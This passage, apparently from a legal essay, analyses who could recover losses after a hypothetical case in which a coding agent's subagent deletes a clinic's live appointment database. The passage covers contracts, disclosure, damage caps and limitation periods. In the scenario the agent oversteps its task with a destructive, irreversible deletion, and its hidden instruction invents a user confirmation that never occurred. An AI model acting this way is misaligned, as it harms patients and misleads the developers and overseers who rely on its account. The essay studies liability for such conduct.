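The earlier clinic case shows how these rules would work together. A software supplier maintains the clinic's appointment system, and one of its developers asks Codex to "remove the duplicate test bookings". The parent agent starts a subagent, which deletes every appointment from the live database. Patients miss their treatment, and one becomes seriously ill.

The log contains the developer's request, the command that deleted the records, and an encrypted instruction. Suppose the instruction reads, "Empty the appointments table. The user has confirmed that it contains only test data," but the developer never confirmed this.

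The clinic's claim against the supplier depends on their contract. If the supplier promised to keep the records safe, the clinic may need to prove only the loss and what it cost. If the supplier promised only to take reasonable care, the clinic must show that the supplier was careless. It can probably do this from readable evidence, such as the agent's access to the live database or the lack of a backup. The instruction makes little difference, because the supplier chose to use an agent and cannot easily blame it.

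The supplier would find it harder to recover its loss from OpenAI. The supplier is a company and the data were for professional use, so it can't claim for their loss under the Directive. It would have to show that OpenAI had broken their contract or was at fault under national law. The instruction would let the supplier prove that Codex had invented the user's confirmation. If the supplier didn't have the instruction, OpenAI could argue that the request was vague, or that one of the supplier's own files had described the database as a test copy.

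The supplier might not have to prove which agent went wrong. In the earlier calculation about the broken login module, a clean tool log couldn't show whether the parent or the subagent was at fault, but it left a 95 per cent chance that one of them was, and OpenAI provides both. However, the calculation left out the possibility that the user's own request or files were to blame, and OpenAI would focus its defence on that. If the two agents came from different companies, the supplier would also need to know which agent had failed.

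OpenAI has an advantage in this dispute because it can decrypt the instruction before deciding whether to rely on it. If the text quotes a misleading file from the supplier, OpenAI can use it as a defence, but it has no reason to volunteer text that contains an invented confirmation. The supplier could ask the court to order disclosure, but A&O Shearman notes that, outside a few special fields, German civil procedure recognises only specific duties to disclose evidence.

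A contractual cap on damages could matter more than the evidence. Suppose the supplier pays 200 euros a month for Codex, its contract with OpenAI limits damages to a year's fees, and it owes the clinic 150,000 euros. Even with perfect proof, it could recover only 2,400 euros from OpenAI, unless national law set the cap aside. The Directive bans only caps that limit what the injured person can claim, so companies can still agree to caps between themselves.

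The patient who became ill is in a better position than either company, because she is a natural person with a physical injury. She could sue OpenAI as the manufacturer of Codex. The delete command would help make her claim plausible, and the court could then order OpenAI to disclose the instruction. She would still have to link the deletion to her illness, mostly with medical evidence. OpenAI might reply that people can't expect a coding tool for professionals to be safe without a backup, and it is unclear how a court would rule on that argument.

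If Codex was defective, the supplier's failure to keep a backup wouldn't reduce what OpenAI owed her. She might also have a claim against the supplier if it made the appointment system and that system was defective. When both companies are liable for the same damage, she can recover the full amount from either without working out how to divide the blame. The company that pays can then try to recover money from the other under national law, and the unreadable instruction could matter again in that dispute.

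| Claim | What the claimant must prove | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic against supplier | A broken promise or carelessness, and the loss | Little changes | Readable evidence is probably enough |
| Supplier against OpenAI | A breach of contract or fault under national law | It can show that Codex invented the confirmation | OpenAI can blame the request or the supplier's files |
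| Patient against OpenAI | Injury, a defect and the link between them | She can point to a specific failure | The court can order disclosure, and presume a defect if OpenAI doesn't comply |

The patient normally has three years to start a claim from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The log may not last that long, so her lawyer should ask the supplier to save it immediately. Without the encrypted string, OpenAI may have nothing to decrypt.

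The supplier can best protect itself before anything goes wrong. Matheson advises makers of medical products to use their contracts with software developers to secure access to the information they would need to investigate a safety issue. A firm that uses coding agents could ask for something similar, such as a promise from the provider to decrypt particular instructions after an incident. A small supplier may not have the bargaining power to get such a promise, but it can still deny the agent access to the live database.
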